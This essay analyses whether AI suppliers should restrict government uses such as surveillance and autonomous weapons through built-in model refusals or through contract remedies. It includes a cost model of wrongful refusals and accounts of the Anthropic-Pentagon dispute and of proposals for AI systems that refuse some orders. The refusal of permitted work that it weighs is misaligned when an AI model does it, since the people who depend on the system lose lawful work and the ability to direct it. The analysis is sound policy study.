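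A government that buys from a neighbour depends on that neighbour. Germany held up Britain's sale of Eurofighters to Saudi Arabia for years, which it could do because German companies make part of the aircraft. Spain is better placed than Saudi Arabia because it makes parts too and could retaliate. But FCAS would make Spain's air force depend on decisions in Paris and Berlin, and the companies' dispute has already shown how one partner can delay the rest.

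A buyer may be better protected if its supplier also depends on it than if it becomes self-sufficient, and mutual dependence costs less. ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, so American chip designers need Europe as Europe needs them. A threat to withhold these machines is stronger than the leverage Turkey had as a maker of F-35 parts, because the F-35 programme could find other manufacturers. Carrying out the threat would also hurt Europe badly. France's insistence on keeping control over ASML's exports suggests that European governments understand the value of this leverage.

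Canada has no company like ASML, the Dutch maker of chipmaking equipment, to give it leverage over American suppliers. According to Reiners, Canada and the EU are looking to work together to strengthen their bargaining power and explore alternatives to American AI. By buying jointly, they could demand better terms than either could alone and share the cost of a fallback. Canada would then depend partly on the EU to keep its side of the agreement, but the EU, unlike the United States, has not threatened to annex Canada.

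## Which AI uses suit built-in limits, and which suit legal remedies?

Customers who fear a cut-off would rather have courts enforce limits, while suppliers who fear misuse would rather build them into the AI. Neither approach is right for every use. Lawyers and economists studied a similar choice decades ago for accidents and pollution, and much of their reasoning applies to AI.

### Preventing harm or charging for it

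Shavell (1983), in *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety*, asked when the law should make people pay for the harm they cause and when it should restrict their actions beforehand. The answer depends on who knows more about the risk, whether the person who causes the harm can pay for it, whether anyone will sue, and what each system costs to run.

Damages give a wrongdoer too little reason to be careful when the harm is larger than the wrongdoer's assets, or when breaches stay hidden. To correct for hidden breaches, *Liability for Accidents* (Shavell, 2008) sets damages at 1/q times the harm, where q is the probability that the wrongdoer has to pay. If only one breach in twenty comes to light, a court would have to award twenty times the harm. By the estimates Shavell cites, suing costs a dollar or more for each dollar that reaches a victim. But those costs arise only when something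 goes wrong, whereas regulators have to be paid every year.

Governments can afford damages, but courts rarely make them pay more than fair compensation, so the expected penalty for a breach that may stay hidden is far too low. Shavell also assumed that victims would sue, but when a ministry breaks a ban on surveillance, the contract claim belongs to the supplier, which has usually lost nothing. Both points favour built-in limits. However, Shavell had a public regulator in mind, and a supplier that sets a classifier's threshold is a private company that often knows less than the ministry about what a request is for.

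In *Property Rules, Liability Rules, and Inalienability*, Calabresi and Melamed (1972) classify legal rights by how the law protects them. Under a property rule, anyone who wants what you have must buy it at a price you accept, so you have a veto. Under a liability rule, they can take it without your consent if they pay a price set by a court or other public body. A house has both kinds of protection, since a private buyer needs the owner's consent but a government building a road doesn't. Some rights are inalienable, so people can't sell them even if they want to, just as they can't sell themselves into slavery.

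A ban on surveillance is a liability rule if damages are the only remedy, because a ministry can break the ban and pay. A built-in refusal works more like a property rule enforced by software.

Calabresi and Melamed favour liability rules, which let one party take something at a price set from outside, where bargaining breaks down. In their example, a town wants to turn 1,000 plots of land into a park. The owners value the plots at $8 million together and the townspeople value the park at $10 million, but there may be no park if enough owners hold out for a bigger share of the gain. Setting the price from outside solves this. Where the parties could easily have bargained, they see no efficiency reason to let one take what it wants. That is why the law punishes a thief who offers to pay for the stolen goods, since otherwise anyone could override an owner's refusal by paying a set price.

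A supplier and a defence ministry bargain before they sign, so this argument supports firm enforcement of any ban they agreed on. It is much weaker in an emergency, because nobody can renegotiate a usage policy while a missile is in the air. A sole supplier with a veto at that moment has the same power to hold out as the last landowner.

### Six questions to ask about a use

These arguments, together with what built-in limits can and can't do, suggest six tests:

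- Is the harm reversible? A court can order a customer to delete extra copies of a program, but it can't bring back someone killed in a strike.
- Can money make up for it? If so, the breach is a bill to settle.
- Will anyone see the breach? Damages can't deter a breach that stays secret.
- Can a machine recognise it? A filter is useless if forbidden requests look like permitted ones.
- What does a wrong refusal cost? It may cost an office worker five minutes, or an air defence crew their lives.
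- Who may decide? Calabresi and Melamed treat this as the first question, because the law must settle who holds a right before it settles how to protect it.

The first three tests show whether a legal remedy can work, and the next two show whether a built-in limit can. The last test matters most when reasonable people disagree about whether a use is wrong.

### When a built-in limit is worth its mistakes

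An invented example shows how the tests trade off. Suppose a ministry has a 1% chance each year of seriously misusing a rented model, and the misuse would do 1,000 units of harm. Without any limits, the expected harm is 10 units a year.

- A contract term alone deters a fifth of the misuse, which leaves an expected 8.
- A built-in limit alone misses 30% of the misuse, which leaves 3. It also costs 1 in lost trust, because the ministry now has to worry about being cut off.
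- The built-in limit has a 2% chance each year of wrongly stopping lawful work. If a wrongful stop costs C, that adds 0.02 × C.

The built-in limit is better when 3 + 1 + 0.02C is less than 8, so when C is less than 200. At that threshold, a wrongful stop does a fifth as much harm as the misuse.

The same calculation works for other numbers. Let L be the expected yearly harm without limits, d the share of misuse that the contract deters, m the share that the built-in limit misses, t the yearly harm from lost trust, w the yearly chance of a wrongful stop and C the harm from one wrongful stop. The built-in limit is the better choice when C is below (L × (1 − d − m) − t) ÷ w.

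| Change to the example | The built-in limit wins when C is below |
|---|---|
| None | 200 |
| It misses 60% of misuse | 50 |
| The yearly chance of a wrongful stop is 10% | 40 |
| The contract deters 80% of misuse | It never wins |
| The misuse would do 100,000 units of harm | 24,950 |

Using built-in limits and legal remedies together usually works better than using either alone. Shavell (1984), in *A Model of the Optimal Use of Liability and Safety Regulation*, reached this result for regulation and lawsuits over accidents, because regulators lack information and lawsuits miss some wrongdoers. If the built-in limit misses 30% of the misuse that the contract fails to deter, the expected harm falls to 2.4, and using both is better than using the contract alone whenever C is below 230. The real gain is probably smaller, since officials who ignore a contract are also the most likely to work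 around the limit.

C is the hardest number to estimate, and the parties will disagree about it. Misuse harms the people under surveillance, while a wrongful stop harms soldiers and those they protect. The supplier suffers little from either, which is a reason not to let it choose the figure alone. The Pentagon evidently thinks C is large. *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026) describes contract records, released after The Intercept sued for them, in which the military sought "minimal refusal rates".

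### Five uses

| Use | Can money repair the harm? | Will the supplier find out? | Can a machine recognise it? | Cost of a wrong refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Excess copying | Yes | Usually, if something counts the copies | Yes | High if it stops a system in use |
| Mass surveillance | No | Rarely | Poorly | Delay to lawful intelligence work |
| Autonomous weapons | No | Rarely | Poorly from the request, better from where the model runs | Possibly lives |
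| Help with mass-casualty weapons | No | Perhaps only after an attack | Fairly well | Usually small |
| Resale to a barred state | No | Sometimes | By account or hardware, not by content | A legitimate customer loses service |

Legal remedies suit excess copying, because the supplier has lost a fee that a court can award. A lock that stops the extra copies from running could shut down a hospital or a supply depot over an unpaid bill. The supplier needs technology to count users reliably, which a meter could do without blocking anyone. Bitmanagement's case would have been simpler if its tracker had merely counted all the users. An official who knows that the meter is running also has a reason to buy enough licences, as in the row where the contract deters 80% of misuse.

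Mass surveillance meets almost none of the conditions for using either built-in limits or legal remedies. According to a CEPA essay, a shortage of skilled people used to limit surveillance. An agency with only one linguist who understood a rare dialect had to choose its targets, but an AI system can process every dialect at once at almost no cost. Each request in such a programme could look proper on its own. *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments* (O'Keefe, 2026) describes a hypothetical system that combines purchased data, camera footage and mortgage applications, finds possible crimes, obtains warrants for more information and recommends prosecutions. Each source is lawful, but a malicious government could still use the system against its opponents.

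Software can detect the volume of searches more easily than their purpose. A supplier could cap the number of people whose records one unit may search in a month and raise the cap when a supervisor enters a legal authority. The cap would sometimes block a lawful search through a foreign network, but the unit would know about the cap in advance, so a wrong refusal would usually delay work by only hours. The contract must define surveillance clearly enough to make the cap's purpose clear. Tillipman notes that OpenAI's ban on "intentionally" using its system for domestic surveillance may not cover information about Americans that turns up as a by-product of another task. Requiring someone to log and review such information would close part of that gap.

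For autonomous weapons, the harm from a wrong refusal depends on timing. A refusal while officers are planning a system wastes a meeting, but one during an attack could lead to the loss of a ship. The safest built-in limits therefore take effect before any fighting, such as never installing the model on a weapon's own computer. OpenAI's contract also cites a Pentagon directive that requires rigorous testing of autonomous systems in realistic conditions before deployment, a check that doesn't require the supplier to act during a battle. Stopping a system remotely in mid-operation is the worst choice, as the reported loss of Starlink coverage in Kherson suggests. People also disagree about whether to ban such weapons. Rozenshtein (2026), in *Congress—Not the Pentagon or Anthropic—Should Set Military AI Rules*, asks whether they might reduce both civilian and military casualties in some situations.

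The case for built-in limits is strongest when an AI is asked to help with weapons that could kill thousands. The potential harm is so large that the limit is worth having even if its mistakes do a lot of damage, as the last row of the break-even table shows. These requests contain technical detail that a classifier can look for. Most wrong refusals affect researchers, and a supplier can reduce them by giving vetted laboratories an account with looser filters. Calabresi and Melamed's idea of an inalienable right fits this use well, since the potential victims are outsiders whom nobody could compensate. A supplier should therefore not be able to sell a ministry an exception.

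Most governments have already renounced biological and chemical weapons by treaty, so they lose little when a model refuses to help make them. Countries with nuclear arsenals have laws that allow them to design warheads, so their laboratories might reasonably ask for a model that will help with that work. The D.C. Circuit cited Claude's refusal to help with such weapons, among other refusals, as a reason for the Pentagon to doubt the model, so a supplier can lose business even over this limit.

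Blocking resale to a barred state raises the least dispute about who may decide, because the supplier is enforcing its own government's law. Export law's criminal penalties also deter much better than court-ordered damages. They work against companies and people within the government's reach, but not against a foreign ministry that quietly passes a model to a friendly neighbour. If the ministry rents the model and shares its account, the supplier can stop the harm by closing the account. A leaked copy of the weights cannot be recalled, so a seller that delivers weights should set its limits beforehand, for example by encrypting them so that they run only on particular chips. The main danger for honest customers is a crude cut-off, like Anthropic's in June 2026.

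### Should a company be able to refuse an elected government?

Emil Michael, the Pentagon's negotiator, called Anthropic's position undemocratic. According to Lawfare, he argued that Congress makes the rules and that no single company should add its own. Rozenshtein, who does not defend the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic, accepts much of this, since nobody would want Lockheed Martin to sell the military an F-35 and then choose its missions. He also asks readers who sympathise with Anthropic to imagine a different president in 2029 and a supplier that refuses to support civil rights enforcement.

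Tillipman replies in Washington Technology's *What rights do AI companies have in government contracts?* (2026) that suppliers routinely restrict the government's use of their products. An agency that buys a commercial product under the ordinary rules starts with the same terms as other customers and has to negotiate for more. When the government signs a contract, it agrees to the limits in it. Rozenshtein adds that a company may refuse to sell without its conditions and the government may then buy elsewhere, so neither can force the other into a deal.

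This reply works well when the contract is signed, but less well once an army depends on the product. Eight months after the break with Anthropic, *The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem* (Toh and Mullins, 2026) reported that it was still unclear whether the Pentagon had an adequate replacement for Claude. Toh and Mullins blame decades of privatisation of military technology. A government that cannot leave its supplier for a year has in effect given the supplier a veto for that year, whatever the contract's legal status. Suppliers therefore have a reason not to change their limits after delivery.

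In *Anthropic's Red Lines Are No Substitute for Public Law*, Gantt (2026), a Harvard law student, agrees with Anthropic's limits but does not think the company should be the one to set them. A new chief executive or impatient shareholders could drop them. Anthropic has already loosened its own safety policy, and its co-founder Jared Kaplan explained that unilateral commitments made little sense if "competitors are blazing ahead". Private limits may also reduce the pressure on Congress to act. Gantt argues that no legislator would have called a hearing if the Pentagon had quietly accepted Anthropic's terms. As a precedent, Gantt cites the exposure of CIA and FBI spying in the 1970s, which led to public outrage and then to the surveillance law of 1978.

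Gantt is right that private limits are fragile. The claim that they delay legislation is harder to judge, because we can't observe what legislators would have done without them. The lesson of the 1970s also came from harm to the people whom the agencies spied on before 1978, and a private limit might have spared some of them. A weak protection that everyone knows to be weak seems better than none, so suppliers should publish their limits and avoid overstating how well they work.

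Suppliers can argue that nobody should have to build something they believe is unsafe. This argument is strongest where the supplier knows more than the buyer. Amodei was judging his own company's product when he warned that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons, and under Shavell's reasoning that judgment would carry weight. Anthropic has no comparable expertise on how much surveillance a democracy should allow. Even on reliability, the military may know what the alternative is and reasonably accept a risk the supplier would not.

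O'Keefe's case for AI systems that refuse some orders doesn't depend on trusting companies. Soldiers and civil servants can refuse illegal orders, and they fear prosecution if they obey them. An AI system that does the work of a whole department could be perfectly obedient, which would remove that check on the president. Someone therefore has to decide what the system will refuse, and O'Keefe wants Congress to do it.

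Under O'Keefe's proposal, Congress would ban AI by default in a few sensitive areas, such as criminal investigations and domestic intelligence. To get a system approved, the president would submit it to Congress with its safeguards, test results, permitted users and allowed modifications, and Congress would vote on it as ordinary legislation. Officials who willfully deployed an unapproved system, and suppliers who willfully helped them, would face penalties. Rozenshtein similarly suggests that Congress could specify what companies must or must not build into AI they sell to the government. Calabresi and Melamed call such rules self-paternalism and compare them to Ulysses having himself tied to the mast. When a legislature orders a built-in limit, it binds its own government in advance, so the objection to a private veto no longer applies.

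The obvious problem is that Congress, as O'Keefe admits, is gridlocked and unpopular. The proposal includes a new office of technical staff to help members judge these systems, though he doubts that staff alone would get them to act. ITIF's *Why Congress Should Step Into the Anthropic Pentagon Dispute* (2026) also recommends limits in statute, along with a Pentagon doctrine on human control and auditing. Legislators have so far proposed more modest measures. Vincent (2026), in *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*, describes a bill from October that would have the Pentagon create reporting requirements and voluntary guidance for large AI contractors. Until Congress passes something stronger, government use of AI will be constrained mostly by private limits and the government's own rules.

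### Designs that combine the two

If the supplier and the government negotiate limits before delivery, they can settle disagreements before anyone depends on the product. They could write a set of test requests, state which ones the model should refuse, and set a maximum rate of wrong refusals. That maximum would put a number on the Pentagon's wish for "minimal refusal rates". The government would then freeze the approved version. The Washington Examiner opinion article *Silicon Valley can’t own the Pentagon’s kill switch* goes further and argues that the government should be able to stop a critical system, return to an earlier version and keep operating if the relationship with the supplier fails.

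The contract should also specify whose decision stands if a filter blocks a lawful request. Tillipman finds that the published parts of OpenAI's deal don't settle this, because they allow the Pentagon all lawful uses but leave OpenAI in charge of its filters. Sam Altman told staff he hoped that good models would keep the government willing to work with the company "even if our safety stack annoys them". The filters therefore depend on OpenAI's bargaining power, and Altman expected at least one competitor to offer to do whatever the government wanted.

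Tamper-evident logs can help expose hidden breaches. The system records each request to the model and adds a fingerprint, a short code computed from that entry and the previous fingerprint. If anyone later alters or deletes an entry, every fingerprint after it stops matching. The customer could still rewrite the whole log, so it has to regularly send the latest fingerprint to an outsider. The fingerprint doesn't reveal the requests, so the method can be used on a classified network. If logs like these raised the chance of catching a breach from one in twenty to one in two, the damages needed to deter it would fall from twenty times the harm to twice. The logs can't help if a unit uses a copy of the model that doesn't keep one, and someone with a clearance still has to read them.

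Notice before suspension reduces the harm from a wrongful suspension, because the customer can correct the mistake or switch to another model, but it also lets a real breach continue during the notice period. A sensible contract would treat blocking a request differently from suspending an account. A classifier can block a request for help with a nerve agent at once, because the customer can still use the model for other work. Suspending an account also stops lawful work, so a notice period like the one American model law once required for disabling software is reasonable. A supplier can't promise that its own government will give notice.

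A neutral arbiter could settle whether a programme breaks the terms. The nearest proposal, in the Toda Peace Institute's *When the Guardrails Come Off*, is for independent technical bodies with security clearances to verify that safeguards work in classified systems. Checking that a filter is running is easier than ruling on whether a programme counts as mass surveillance, so an arbiter would need legal authority as well as engineers. American procurement rules leave little room for binding arbitration, but Tillipman points out that the Pentagon's AI deals may be "other transactions", which are flexible agreements outside those rules. The parties to such an agreement can write their own dispute procedure.

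The contract would still need a rule for the weeks before the arbiter decides. It could let a disputed military operation continue, with full logging, while holding back a disputed programme that collects data on the country's own citizens. The rule would depend on how much harm a wrong refusal would do, and a surveillance programme can usually wait a month. A government would have to accept in advance that the arbiter might rule against it, and courts would be reluctant to enforce such a ruling against an army at war.

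In the last design, the supplier gives up any means of stopping the model remotely, and in return the customer lets auditors inspect how people use it. Anthropic had no means of stopping Claude Gov remotely, but the arrangement didn't include such audits. Tillipman thinks the government's lack of audit rights over AI suppliers is the more serious failure. With those rights, the government could look for hidden functions in a new version.

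This trade would appeal most to a foreign ministry that worries about Washington, because the supplier could not switch off a copy running on the ministry's own computers. The supplier would take the larger risk. An auditor could check whether anyone had retrained the model to remove its refusals by comparing a fingerprint of the ministry's weights with one that both sides recorded at delivery, but only if the ministry showed the auditor every copy.
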